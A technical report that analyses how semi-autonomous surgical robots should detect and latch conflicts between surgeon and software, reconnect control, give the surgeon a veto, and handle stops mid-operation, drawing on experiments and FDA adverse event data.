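A speed limit or command filter changes a command and lets the robot continue, whereas a lock prevents all motion until somebody releases it. If the software commands 10 millimetres per second towards an artery, a limit of 2 millimetres per second gives the surgeon five times as long to react, but the instrument still moves towards the artery.

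RoboAssist uses a filter when the humanoid walks near the surgeon:

v = α(d) · v_planned if d > 0

v = 0 if d ≤ 0

Here d is the robot's distance from a protected zone around the surgeon, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the robot approaches it. The robot stops at the boundary, but the stop isn't latched, so if the zone shifts and d becomes positive again, the formula immediately permits motion.

An experiment at the German Aerospace Center shows that a robot can be stationary without being locked. In *Continuous Transitions between Levels of Autonomy based on Virtual Fixtures*, Hagmann, Hellings-Kuß and colleagues had software pull a simulated instrument along a path with a virtual force of 2 newtons. After 2.2 seconds, the instrument met a virtual wall, slowed and stopped where the opposing forces balanced. The software was still pulling, so the instrument would presumably have started moving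 again if the wall had disappeared.

How reliable a speed limit is also depends on where it runs. The kidney robot's limits are part of its control software, so a fault in that software could disable them. The arm has its own safety-rated limit on tool speed, but Universal Robots lists a tolerance of 50 millimetres per second for it, which is 25 times the robot's cutting speed. Another function slows the arm so that it can always stop within a set distance, with a tolerance of 40 millimetres. These functions are designed for factories and are too coarse to protect a 6-millimetre margin.

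### How far the instrument travels before it stops

The distance an instrument travels after a problem begins is approximately:

distance = speed × total delay + braking distance

The total delay in stopping the robot includes the time taken to detect the problem, decide to stop and send the signal to the motors. At 2 millimetres per second, the kidney robot's needle takes 3 seconds to cross a 6-millimetre margin. A supervisor has that long to notice an error and stop the arm, provided the margin is 6 millimetres thick.

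Ge and colleagues measured stopping distance by pressing the ARTS button ten times at each of several speeds. The tool travelled 0.72 millimetres before stopping from 10 millimetres per second, 1.46 from 20 and 7.76 from 100. At its original speed, the tool would cover each of these distances in 72 to 78 milliseconds. The tenfold increase in speed made the stopping distance about 11 times longer, whereas with a constant braking force and no delay it would have been 100 times longer. The measurements came from the arm controller's own stop report, which may leave out delays in the button and relay.

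The table compares travel during these and other delays. Only the ARTS row includes braking, and its distances are estimates from the measured stops.

| Source of delay | Delay | Travel at 2 mm/s | Travel at 60 mm/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control period, kidney robot's cutting arm | 2 ms | 0.004 mm | 0.12 mm |
| Control period, kidney robot's vacuum arm | 8 ms | 0.016 mm | 0.48 mm |
| RoboAssist's response to force | 20 ms | 0.04 mm | 1.2 mm |
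| ARTS stop button | About 75 ms | 0.15 mm | 4.5 mm |
| Average detection delay in Huang and colleagues' test | 0.98 s | 2.0 mm | 59 mm |
| RoboAssist's response to camera images | 4.8 s | 9.7 mm | 290 mm |

Faster motor control would therefore help very little. A detector as slow as Huang and colleagues' and a stop like that of ARTS would together take about 1.06 seconds. The needle would travel 2.1 millimetres in that time, leaving almost 4 millimetres of a full 6-millimetre margin.

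The kidney robot's margins averaged only 2.17 millimetres at their thinnest points. A needle that turned towards the tumour there would reach it in about 1.1 seconds, so the same detector and stop would halt it almost at the tumour's surface. RoboAssist's camera monitor, which relies on a large vision-language model, would be too slow even for the full margin.

### Resetting a latched stop

A conflict lock has to latch, because locking can remove the evidence of the conflict. Suppose the surgeon pulls back while the software pushes forward, and the robot locks. Once the surgeon relaxes their hand, the two commands no longer oppose each other. Without a latch, the robot would then release itself, and the software could push forward again.

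Jia and colleagues give a simple rule for a latched stop:

L_k = E_k or (L_(k−1) and not R_k)

L is 1 when the robot is locked, E is 1 when the monitor detects a problem, and R is 1 when someone gives the reset signal. The robot is locked if there is a problem now, or if it was already locked and nobody has reset it. For example:

| Event | E | R | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
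| Force suddenly rises | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Someone tries to reset while the force is still high | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Force returns to normal | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Someone resets | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under this rule, if the reset button sticks, R stays at 1 and the robot unlocks as soon as each problem ends. The safeguard reset on the Universal Robots arms avoids this by responding only when the reset signal changes from low to high, which a stuck button can't make happen a second time.

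Before a reset takes effect, the robot should also check that the surgeon is ready. *Interlock mechanisms to disengage and engage a teleoperation mode*, a Verb Surgical patent by Savall, Miller and colleagues (2022), lists eleven conditions for teleoperation. For example, the surgeon must be sitting down, looking at the display and holding a hand control that the system can track accurately, and the console must not be set up for transport. If any condition is no longer met, the system can disconnect the hand controls from the instruments.

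Requiring many conditions at once causes more interruptions. If each of eleven sensors independently gave one false warning per 100 hours, the surgeon would lose control about once every nine hours. Sensors can also react too late. ARTS detects when the surgeon's head leaves the viewer, but only after a noticeable delay, which Ge and colleagues have not measured. The instrument can still move during that delay.

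In the patent's main claim, the system also enters teleoperation once the claim's conditions are met. A conflict lock would also need a deliberate reset. ARTS and RoboAssist both require one, but neither paper specifies who may perform it. A sensible minimum would be for the console surgeon to confirm that the cause is understood and for someone at the bedside to confirm that nobody is touching the arms.

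The meaning of a touch on the arm depends on the robot's mode. *Event-based device-behavior switching in surgical human-robot interaction*, by Comparetti, Beretta and colleagues, describes a neurosurgical system that normally treats touch as a fault in every mode except hands-on guidance. The exception is one planned point in the procedure, when a touch switches the robot from autonomous motion to hands-on guidance. A locked robot should not interpret an assistant's accidental push as a request to take over.

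Finally, the reset should discard the software's old plan, because a paused arm could otherwise resume the movement that caused the conflict. RoboAssist ends the current task when it locks, and the kidney robot takes a new image and makes a new plan after each rejection. A robot with a conflict lock could do both, ending the task when it locks and making a new plan from a new image after the reset.

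### Reconnecting the surgeon's hands

While software moves the instrument, the surgeon's hand controls may stay where they were. If the surgeon then takes over, the positions of hand and instrument no longer match. Ferraguti, Preda and colleagues (2015), in *An Energy Tank-Based Interactive Control Architecture for Autonomous and Teleoperated Robotic Surgery*, explain why this can make the tool jump. Many controllers with force feedback connect the hand control and instrument through a virtual spring:

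F = K · (x_hand − x_tool)

The test used a spring stiffness K of 50 newtons per metre, and the hand control started about 80 millimetres out of position. Connecting the two directly would have produced a sudden force of 50 × 0.08 = 4 newtons on both.

To avoid the jump, motors can move the hand control into position before it is connected. The surgeon has to wait for this, and grabbing the control too early can make the system unstable. Alternatively, the system can leave the mismatch in place and treat the starting positions as the new zero, as the da Vinci's clutch does. The surgeon can then start at once, but Ferraguti and colleagues object that the surgeon must mentally correct for the offset throughout. This objection is probably weaker for surgeons who routinely use a clutch.

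Their own method gradually reduces the offset. At first the spring pulls only on the hand control, guiding the surgeon's hand towards the matching position while the instrument stays still. The software then scales the force on the instrument by a factor between 0 and 1, which depends on two distances: the current gap between hand and tool, and the part of the original offset not yet removed. The factor is 0 if either distance is 10 millimetres or more. It reaches 1 once both are 5 millimetres or less, and then stays at 1. If both are 7.5 millimetres before then, each contributes a factor of 0.5, so the instrument receives a quarter of the force.

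Changing the spring in this way can add energy to the system and cause oscillations. The controller therefore uses an "energy tank" to track the available energy, and sets the connecting force to zero if the level falls too low.

The researchers tested the handover on a robot that had inserted a needle into a model abdomen. They pretended that the needle had missed its target, and an operator took over to pull it out and reinsert it. The needle did not jump or oscillate during the handover. This was a single demonstration, and the needle's orientation stayed fixed because the hand control could not exert twisting forces.

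ARTS uses a simpler rule for orientation, reconnecting an instrument only when the handle's orientation is within 10 degrees of the instrument's. It also holds both handles in place while the surgeon's head is away from the viewer, so they don't drift. A lock could hold them this way too, but a surgeon might be startled if the handles suddenly became rigid.

Returning control to the software requires similar care. Comparetti and colleagues repeated a sequence of five mode changes 19 times and found no unwanted jumps. But when their robot switched to autonomous mode, it started moving within a tenth of a second, at the highest acceleration its settings allowed. In Hagmann and colleagues' system, the user acknowledges each change of autonomy level, and the software then builds up its motion gradually. This approach is better suited to restarting after a conflict, because the surgeon can see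 which way the instrument is heading before it has gone far.

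## Whether the surgeon's input should always prevail

A conflict lock can stop the software's motion, the surgeon's motion or both. The argument for letting the surgeon's input prevail is much stronger when the surgeon is trying to stop the robot than when the surgeon is trying to move it.

### Three designs

A software-only lock makes the robot ignore the software's commands and keep following the surgeon. The artificial hand that Mouchoux and colleagues tested worked this way in its most robust mode. A full lock makes the robot ignore both and hold the instrument still until somebody resets the robot. A software override blocks some of the surgeon's movements, as the Mako does when a surgeon pushes the cutter past the planned edge.

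The table compares how the three designs would respond to different errors.

| Situation | Software-only lock | Full lock | Software override |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surgeon pulls back from bleeding that the software has failed to detect | The surgeon gets clear at once | The instrument stays in place until a reset | The robot may block the withdrawal |
| The surgeon's hand slips towards an artery | The instrument follows the slip | The instrument stops, if detection is fast enough | The instrument stops at the boundary, if the map is right |
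| Surgeon and software both mistake the artery for the duct | No conflict, so no lock | No conflict, so no lock | The robot stops only if a separate, correct boundary protects the artery |

People who favour surgeon priority would choose the software-only lock for every conflict. Their argument has four premises: the surgeon's input shows what the surgeon intends, the surgeon knows more than the software, the surgeon will object when the software is wrong, and whoever is responsible for the patient must be able to decide.

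### Whether the input shows what the surgeon intends

For most of an operation, the surgeon's hand movements are a good guide to what the surgeon intends. But hands also tremble and slip, and the robot can misread a deliberate signal.

Tremor is the easiest of these problems to solve. A healthy hand trembles at roughly ten cycles a second, which is faster than most deliberate movements. A simple filter with a cutoff of two cycles a second would reduce the tremor to about a fifth, but it would also delay deliberate movements by about 80 milliseconds. If the software were advancing the tip at 2 millimetres per second, the tip would travel another 0.16 millimetres during that delay.

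A slip is harder to filter out because an emergency withdrawal can be just as sudden. The direction of movement can help tell them apart. An instrument that backs out the way it came in is moving through space that was clear a moment ago, while a jerk forwards or sideways may hit something. But backing out can tear tissue if the jaws are holding it.

The robot can also misinterpret an unrelated signal. If it accepts spoken commands, it might react when the surgeon tells an assistant to stop.

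Someone who favours surgeon priority can reply that the robot can use a doubtful signal to stop the software without using it to move the instrument. A needless pause in the software's motion will often delay the operation by only a few seconds, whereas a needless movement can cut something. This reply defends only part of the premise, because it supports stopping the software at any plausible sign of an objection but not following every movement of the surgeon's hand.

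### Whether the surgeon knows more

A surgeon has usually examined the patient, read the history and watched the whole operation, while the software has only the data its designers gave it. Yet orthopaedic surgeons already accept a robot that overrides their hand movements.

The Mako does this with a virtual fixture at the edge of the planned cut. In its simplest form, such a boundary acts like a spring:

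F = K · d if d > 0

F = 0 if d ≤ 0

Here d is how far the tool has gone past the boundary, K is the spring's stiffness and F is the force pushing the tool back. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Attention Based Cognitive Human–Robot Collaboration for Pedicle Screw Placement*, used a similar spring, with a sideways stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, to hold a bone drill to a planned line. A steady sideways push of 3 newtons would therefore move the surgeon's hand control 3 millimetres off the line, and the drill 1 millimetre, because the system scaled hand movements down to a third. A spring of this type always gives way a little, and a harder push moves the tool further.

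The Mako is a weaker counterexample than it appears, because the surgeon has already approved the planned cut. When the arm resists the surgeon's hand, the software is using its better information about the blade's position to enforce that earlier decision, not to replace it with a better one.

That information is only as accurate as the alignment between the plan and the patient. Cho and colleagues report that current robots typically do not check this alignment independently. Soft tissue, unlike bone, changes shape during the operation, which is why the robot that removed tumours from model kidneys took a new image before each cut. In a commentary accompanying *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026), Russell Taylor of Johns Hopkins University argues that models of the individual patient should keep a robot's actions within protective boundaries.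 In soft tissue, the software would have to redraw those boundaries throughout the operation, and the surgeon could not approve each new version in advance.

*An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety* also provides direct evidence that less experienced surgeons can misjudge anatomy. It describes a test on trainees who had typically taken part in more than 60 gallbladder removals. Without AI, their accuracy in identifying two landmarks for a safe dissection was only 64% and 62%. Trainees with AI identified the gallbladder's surface more precisely and chose safer places to start.

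*Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy* (Ishibayashi, Inaki and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar benefit in stomach cancer surgery. The software highlighted the pancreas and three nearby blood vessels on recorded video. Twenty surgeons, who had performed a median of three stomach removals as the main operator, drew the line where they would cut the membrane over the pancreas. Three experts then rated the lines without knowing which ones the surgeons had drawn with AI.

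The odds of a surgeon drawing an unsafe line were 75% lower with AI. If surgeons had drawn unsafe lines 40% of the time without AI, they would have drawn them about 14% of the time with it. But every surgeon drew the unaided line first and then watched the same scene again with AI, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing it twice. In a separate test that avoided this problem, AI helped the surgeons identify an important artery 9.5 seconds sooner, though they identified it correctly every time even without AI.

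The software's own outlines were often poor. Its score for that artery was 0.28, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match with an expert's outline and 0 means no overlap. If the two outlines had equal areas, each would cover about 44% of the other. Such an outline can still help a surgeon as a hint to look more closely. But it isn't accurate enough to overrule the surgeon, because a robot that used it as a hard boundary would leave much of the artery unprotected and block safe movements beside it.

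### Whether the surgeon objects when the software is wrong

A software-only lock depends on the assumption that the surgeon will notice a dangerous software command and resist it. Morais, Godbole and colleagues tested a related assumption in a 2026 experiment with 19 surgeons, according to STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), an article in a surgical newsletter. The surgeons viewed 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder removals, with overlays suggesting where to cut, and could accept or reject each suggestion. The researchers used mock overlays instead of a real AI system so that they could deliberately include wrong suggestions.

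The surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong suggestions (60.6%) and 76.9% of the correct ones. Overall, 65.4% of their decisions were right. These figures imply about 160 correct suggestions, of which the surgeons rejected about 37.

The surgeons therefore failed to reject some of the wrong suggestions. They rejected 28 wrong suggestions and about 37 correct ones, so only about 43% of their rejections were justified. Real software would presumably be wrong less often than these overlays, which would make that percentage lower. If 5% of suggestions were wrong and surgeons rejected wrong and correct suggestions at the same rates as here, they would reject about 20 wrong suggestions and 220 correct ones in every 1,000, and only about 8% of their rejections would be justified. Some rejections of correct suggestions may have been harmless, though, because a surgeon can turn down one good incision line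 in favor of another.

In a real operation, unlike in the experiment, the surgeon sees moving tissue, can shift the camera for a better view and knows that a mistake could injure the patient. These differences could make surgeons more careful, but fatigue and time pressure could have the opposite effect. The sample was also small. Even if all 71 decisions were independent, the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 49% to 71%, and the range is probably wider because decisions by the same surgeon are unlikely to be independent.

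Accepting a wrong suggestion also does not prove that the suggestion caused the error, since the surgeon might have made the same mistake alone. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, when doctors saw an AI's wrong diagnosis, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the AI's wrong diagnosis was hidden from them, their first diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference was not statistically significant.

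Stricter measures of the AI's influence give lower figures. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 pathology experts made assessments before and after seeing AI advice. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors more severe.

Experience makes clinicians less likely to be misled by wrong AI suggestions, but not enough to support the premise that the surgeon's input should always prevail. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5%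 when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

This result is worrying for surgical robots because a robot that works well for months would give the surgeon far more reason to trust it than ten correct suggestions would. Surgeons may become less likely to object as the software improves, so they could be least prepared to catch the errors that remain.

### When supervisors intervene

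Participants in these experiments judged each case when asked. A surgeon who supervises a moving robot must also decide when to look for an error and when to act. Nobody appears to have published data on how quickly surgeons react to a surgical robot's mistakes, but there is some evidence from other robots.

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot as it explored tunnels. The researchers had recorded the robot's movements in advance, so everyone saw the same failures, such as the robot getting stuck in a narrow passage. Participants could intervene once in each of four scenarios by giving the robot a new point to drive to.

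Novices intervened earlier than people with more robotics experience, who gave the robot time to recover by itself. Waiting seemed to help, as the robot explored significantly more of the tunnels after an intermediate or experienced operator intervened than it did alone. Interventions by novices made no significant difference. Yet among the 19 participants who rated their confidence, novices were about as confident as experienced operators, at 7.0 and 6.8 out of 10.

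In one scenario, the robot did better without human help. It moved normally for most of the run, but near the end it took a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this. Participants had mostly relied on visible signs of trouble, such as a robot stopped against a wall, and this error produced none. A surgical robot moving smoothly towards a mislabelled artery would also show no visible sign of trouble.

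The experienced operators' patience would also be risky in surgery. One participant described waiting 10 to 20 seconds to see whether the robot would free itself. A needle moving at 2 millimetres per second would travel 20 to 40 millimetres in that time. A surgeon therefore has to intervene before knowing whether the software would have corrected itself, so some unnecessary interventions are unavoidable.

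Most participants, especially the novices, said they would prefer the robot to ask for help. A surgical robot could do this when its software is uncertain, but it would not ask about errors the software makes with confidence.

### Errors that surgeon and software share

A detector that relies on the surgeon's disagreement cannot catch a wrong suggestion that the surgeon accepts. If the software made 100 wrong suggestions and surgeons rejected them at the rate in the incision experiment, they would reject about 39. A detector that caught 95% of these conflicts would catch about 37 errors, and a perfect detector would catch only two more, because the other 61 errors would cause no conflict.

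One remedy is to have the robot stop even without a conflict between surgeon and AI, for example when touch and vision don't match or when an instrument reaches a fixed boundary around a known artery.

Another remedy is to obtain the surgeon's judgement before the software can influence it. The surgeon could mark the intended incision on the screen before the software displays its own line. In the diagnosis experiment, doctors' own diagnosis differed from the AI's wrong answer 60% of the time when they could not see that answer, compared with 43% when they could. If roughly the same held in surgery, hiding the software's suggestion would expose more of its errors but still miss about two in five. Marking each cut would also add a step, which might be acceptable for a few planned incisions but would be impractical for the hundreds of small movements that free an organ from the tissue around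 it.

### Control that depends on the surgeon's gaze

Chen and colleagues tried to make sure the surgeon was at least paying attention. Their robot drills the hole for a pedicle screw, which anchors an implant in the spine. The surgeon advances the drill by pushing a hand control and wears a headset that displays a model of the vertebra and tracks the surgeon's gaze. The more the surgeon looks at the task, the more of the drilling the robot does.

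The software first calculates an attention level, α, which is the share of the past two seconds that the surgeon's gaze has rested on the vertebra, the drill or another relevant object. It then sets the robot's share of control, w:

w = 0 if α < 0.1

w = (α − 0.1) / 0.8 if α is from 0.1 to 0.9

w = 1 if α > 0.9

If the surgeon has looked at the task for one of the past two seconds, α is 0.5 and so is w. At w = 1, the robot advances by itself at a set speed of 1 millimetre per second. At w = 0, it provides no forward motion, so the surgeon has to push.

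If a fully attentive surgeon suddenly looks away, the robot's share under this formula begins to fall after 0.2 seconds and reaches zero after 1.8 seconds. The drill would advance by up to about 1 millimetre in that time, plus a little more because the software also smooths the attention level. A robot that ignored the surgeon's gaze could drill up to 20 millimetres during a 20-second distraction.

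The researchers tested the system on three people, who each drilled a 30-millimetre hole in synthetic bone under three conditions: full robot control, full human control and gaze-based control. During each attempt, the participants spent 20 seconds doing mental arithmetic on a separate screen. With gaze-based control, the drill moved least during the distraction, and participants pushed least over the whole task. This is encouraging, but the study was tiny, and the safety measure favoured the new system because the researchers counted any movement during the distraction as unsafe and had designed the system to stop moving when people looked away. They planned to run clinical trials next.

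Oddly, the design gives the surgeon control when the surgeon stops paying attention. The robot still resists sideways movement, but the published formula lets the hand control move freely along the drilling direction. A distracted surgeon who leaned on it could push the drill too deep. It would be safer to combine the gaze signal with a full lock, or at least with a depth limit that applies to the surgeon too.

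Tracking gaze would not have helped in the incision experiment either, because the surgeons presumably looked at the wrong suggestions before they accepted them. A gaze-based interlock would have allowed the robot to carry out all 43.

### Whether the responsible person must be able to decide

The remaining premise is that a surgeon who has to answer for an injury should, in fairness, be able to decide what the instrument does. A robot that blocked the surgeon from withdrawing the instrument while the patient bled would clearly violate this principle.

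But a supervisor who has the final say may still be unable to prevent an injury. Where the kidney robot's margins are thinnest, they would have about a second to stop a needle that turned towards the tumour. Surgeons can also give up control without noticing. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from a US society of gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons, warns that they may passively accept an incorrect recommendation.

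These objections suggest that designers should give surgeons more time and better information, for instance by slowing the instrument near important structures or requiring approval before each cut. They do not favour giving the software the final say. They also suggest that responsibility should depend on who actually has control. A manufacturer decides how much disagreement triggers a lock and which movements the software can block, so it is hard to see why the surgeon alone should answer for the results.

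Patients seem to want the surgeon in charge. Wu, Varnado and colleagues (2026), in *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, interviewed 50 people who had recently had surgery at one US hospital. Most (56%) were highly willing to have surgery with a semi-autonomous robot. Nearly all wanted the surgeon to have a high level of control over every part of the operation they were asked about, including changes of plan such as stopping the operation. Only 38% wanted the robot to have a high level of control over the instruments.

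All the participants expected the surgeon to be physically present, watch the robot and intervene if necessary, and 74% would want to know beforehand how the surgeon would deal with a system failure. Some worried that surgeons who relied on robots would lose the skill to take over. About 90% of the patients the researchers approached did not take part, and the robot was hypothetical, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

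*Patient Perceptions of Robotic-Assisted Hip and Knee Arthroplasty Among Orthopaedic Outpatient Attendees* reports a survey of 117 outpatients in Ireland, 87% of whom would want to know in advance if a robot were involved. On average, they rated the robot's independence at 4.3 on a scale from 0 (full surgeon control) to 10 (complete autonomy). Patients may therefore expect the surgeon to be in control but have only a vague idea of how the surgeon and robot divide the work.

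Patients' wishes are a reason to give surgeons control, but they are not evidence that surgeons will catch the software's errors. Participants in Wu and colleagues' study expected an alert surgeon who would step in when needed, but the incision experiment suggests that surgeons often would not do so.

### A veto for the surgeon

The evidence supports giving the surgeon a veto, which is narrower than letting the surgeon's input always prevail. The surgeon could stop the software at any time and for any reason, but the robot would not have to carry out every movement of the surgeon's hand. After a veto, the surgeon could continue manually at a limited speed. The robot would still respond to dangers that both the surgeon and the software had missed, such as an unexpected contact.

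A veto should take very little effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. Surgeons might likewise hesitate to use a veto if it always led to a latched stop and a long reset. A light press on a pedal could instead pause only the software, and the robot could lock fully only when there is evidence of a fault or an immediate danger.

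Software should be able to block the surgeon only in limited circumstances. The case for blocking is strongest at a boundary that the surgeon approved beforehand, in tissue that keeps its shape, when the alignment was checked recently. Even there, the surgeon needs a way past the boundary, because someone may have knocked a tracking marker out of place since the check. Crossing it should take an action that a slip is unlikely to produce, such as holding down a separate pedal while moving the tool slowly. The robot should normally let the surgeon withdraw the instrument without an override, unless its jaws are closed on tissue, because a surgeon who has just seen bleeding may have no time to press a separate pedal.

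## What a stop costs the patient and the operation

A veto or a lock leaves the instrument motionless inside a patient who is breathing and may be bleeding. If the instrument isn't touching tissue, this usually only delays the operation. But an instrument that is gripping or piercing tissue can injure it by staying still, and some operations cannot be delayed even when every instrument is in a safe place.

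### Holding, yielding and withdrawing

Once the arm has stopped, the robot can hold its position, yield to gentle force from the tissue, or withdraw the instrument. In its simplest form, yielding follows this rule:

v = (F − F₀) / B if F > F₀

v = 0 if F ≤ F₀

Here F is the force of the tissue on the instrument, and v is the speed at which the instrument gives way. F₀ is the force below which the instrument stays still, and B is its resistance to movement.

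Suppose a grasper is holding an organ that moves 10 millimetres with each breath, at 12 breaths a minute, and each millimetre of stretch adds 0.3 newtons. (These figures, like those for the vessel and needle below, are invented.) If the grasper holds its position, the force on the organ rises by up to 3 newtons with every breath. Suppose instead that the grasper yields and moves with the organ, with F₀ at 0.5 newtons and B at 0.1 newtons per millimetre per second. The organ's top speed is about 6.3 millimetres per second, so the force reaches about 0.5 + 0.1 × 6.3 = 1.1 newtons.

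To yield to tissue, the arm must measure force accurately. Joint data alone are too imprecise for a threshold of 0.5 newtons, so an arm that relied on them could drift when no tissue was pushing on it. Yang and colleagues' shaft sensor would be barely accurate enough.

If the robot holds still while a grasper is pulling on a blood vessel, the grasper keeps pulling. If the vessel has stretched by 4 millimetres and each millimetre adds 0.5 newtons, the pull stays at 2 newtons. Under the yielding rule, the grasper would move 3 millimetres towards the vessel and reduce the pull to 0.5 newtons. Withdrawing by the same distance would increase the pull to 3.5 newtons. The jaws should stay closed meanwhile, because they may be all that is stopping the vessel from bleeding.

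A curved suturing needle can usually stay halfway through tissue for a while. Unlike a straight needle, it is difficult to withdraw because it has to leave along its own curve. If the curve has a radius of 10 millimetres and a quarter of a circle is inside the tissue, the needle bulges up to 2.9 millimetres from the straight line between its entry point and its tip. Pulling it out along that line would cut a band of tissue up to 2.9 millimetres wide.

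In the fourth case, a stop can harm the patient through delay alone, without any dangerous force. When surgeons cut a tumour out of a kidney, they often clamp the kidney's artery to limit bleeding. This also cuts off the kidney's oxygen, so surgeons commonly try to remove the clamp within about half an hour. The robot that Kilmer and colleagues tested on model kidneys needed about 12 minutes per tumour. A 26-minute stop, the length of one recent da Vinci failure, would bring the total to 38 minutes before anyone had sewn up the cut.

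| Situation | Hold | Yield to gentle force | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curved needle halfway through tissue | Usually safe for a short time, but the needle strains tissue that moves | Reduces the strain | Tears tissue unless the needle follows its curve |
| Grasper pulling on a vessel | Keeps up the pull | Relaxes the pull, with the jaws closed. Usually the best choice | Pulls harder, or releases the vessel if the jaws open |
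| Instrument held still while the patient breathes | Force rises and falls with every breath | Follows the organ. Usually the best choice if the jaws are closed on tissue | Best if the jaws are empty |
| Kidney with a clamped artery | The kidney remains without blood | No help | No help, unless it lets someone reach the clamp sooner |

A locking system therefore needs data on what the instrument was doing. The robot's joint sensors can show whether the jaws are closed, but it may have no sensor that detects a clamp on an artery. Staff could record the clamp when they apply it. This is probably more reliable than having software infer it from the camera, since the software in the Seoul rabbit operations usually got the phase wrong.

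### What happens when a da Vinci stops

The da Vinci's fault detectors can already stop the robot, and so can the staff. Intuitive Surgical's *da Vinci Si* (2014), a draft manual for an older model, classifies faults as recoverable or non-recoverable. After a recoverable fault, staff press a "Recover" button and continue, but after a non-recoverable one they have to restart the whole system.

Pressing the emergency stop button counts as a recoverable fault. The instruments stay in their last commanded position and closed grips remain closed, but the gripping force may decrease. A grasper holding a bleeding vessel shut could therefore lose its grip even though the arm has not moved.

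A restart is more disruptive. Staff must first remove every instrument, though the camera can stay in. The picture disappears from the console and the touchscreen during the restart, so the team can't use it to watch for bleeding. If an instrument can't safely come out, someone has to watch its arm throughout the restart to make sure it doesn't move. If the jaws are closed on tissue, staff open them by hand with a release tool, but turning the tool too far or the wrong way can move the instrument.

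*Robot-Assisted Surgery Requiring an Intraoperative Transition to Laparoscopic Surgery* (Kizaki, Samejima and colleagues, 2026) describes a stop of this kind in Japan. A surgeon had removed a 54-year-old woman's uterus with a da Vinci X and was checking for bleeding when the robot shut down. One of its instruments was gripping the left infundibulopelvic ligament, which carries the ovary's blood vessels. The team called the manufacturer and tried several times to restore the system, but failed. They pressed the emergency stop, opened the instrument's jaws with the release kit, removed the robot's instruments and finished the operation with hand-held ones through the same incisions.

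The change took 26 minutes, about 13% of the 202-minute operation. The patient's vital signs stayed stable and she recovered without complications. Kizaki and colleagues point out that a bleeding patient would have needed a faster response. A technician later traced the shutdown to a communication error inside the console. It was the hospital's only non-recoverable system error in 678 robotic operations. Two other errors had been recoverable, and the surgeons had continued with the robot.

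Sometimes the team has to get the robot away from the patient within seconds. In 2026, Hübler, Hensel and Niebhagen published a simulation in which six hospital teams responded to a cardiac arrest during robotic surgery. Disconnecting the robot and moving it clear took an average of 21 seconds with the da Vinci and 41 seconds with Medtronic's Hugo. This step took up about half of the delay before chest compressions with the da Vinci and 70% with the Hugo. With practice, the average delay fell from 58 seconds in the first simulation to 32 in the third, a few months later.

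A conflict lock must not delay resuscitation by making staff complete a reset before they can open the jaws or move the arms. The release therefore has to work while the robot is locked. On the da Vinci Si, for example, staff can still move the arms by hand after a fault.

The worst combination is a non-recoverable fault during heavy bleeding. *Design and Implementation of an Emergency Undocking Curriculum for Robotic Surgery* describes training for this situation. Five teams dissected a tumour next to a major vessel in an artificial model with circulating fluid, and the instructors remotely triggered a major bleed and a robot fault together. Bleeding could itself trigger a lock and so produce the same combination, because it is one of the most likely reasons for a surgeon to pull back suddenly while the software continues forward.

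### Fourteen years of FDA reports

The largest early record of robot failures comes from the FDA's public database of device problems. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues used software to extract details from 10,624 of its reports, filed between 2000 and 2013, and checked the results by hand. The reports included 8,061 malfunctions, 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths. US surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations over the same period.

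The reports most relevant to a lock are the 536 system errors, in which the robot's safety checks found a fault that the robot could not clear by itself.

| What the team did | Reports of system errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Restarted the robot | 231 | 43% |
| Converted to another surgical technique | 330 | 62% |
| Rescheduled the operation | 133 | 25% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some teams did more than one of these things, such as restarting the robot and then converting anyway.

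Reporters classified 24 of the 536 system errors (4.5%) as injuries or deaths, compared with 54 of 1,078 reports (5.0%) of unintended operation, a category that includes instruments moving without a command. So reports of robots that stopped involved harm about as often as reports of robots that did something unintended. The comparison is rough, because the unintended operation category also includes instruments that didn't work, and a report of an injury does not prove that the malfunction caused it.

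One report from a chest operation shows how a stop can contribute to an injury. An electronic part failed and caused a non-recoverable error. The team had too little training in handling such faults, and the surgeon chose to have the camera operated by hand instead of converting. The operation became very long, the gas that kept the working space open escaped, and the patient was injured. Alemzadeh and colleagues attribute the outcome to the combination of these causes.

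These reports greatly exaggerate how often a system error ends the robotic part of an operation. Manufacturers and distributors filed about 98% of them, and a stop that staff cleared in a minute may never have reached the database. The reported malfunction rate was 0.46% of operations, about a sixth of the 3% average in studies by individual hospitals. The reports also don't show whether robots became safer. Annual reports grew 32-fold between 2006 and 2013 while annual operations grew tenfold, but the manufacturer changed its reporting practices in 2012, and publicity may have prompted more reports.

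*Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* (Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2026) still bases its account of malfunctions mainly on the reports from 2000 to 2013.

### Newer counts

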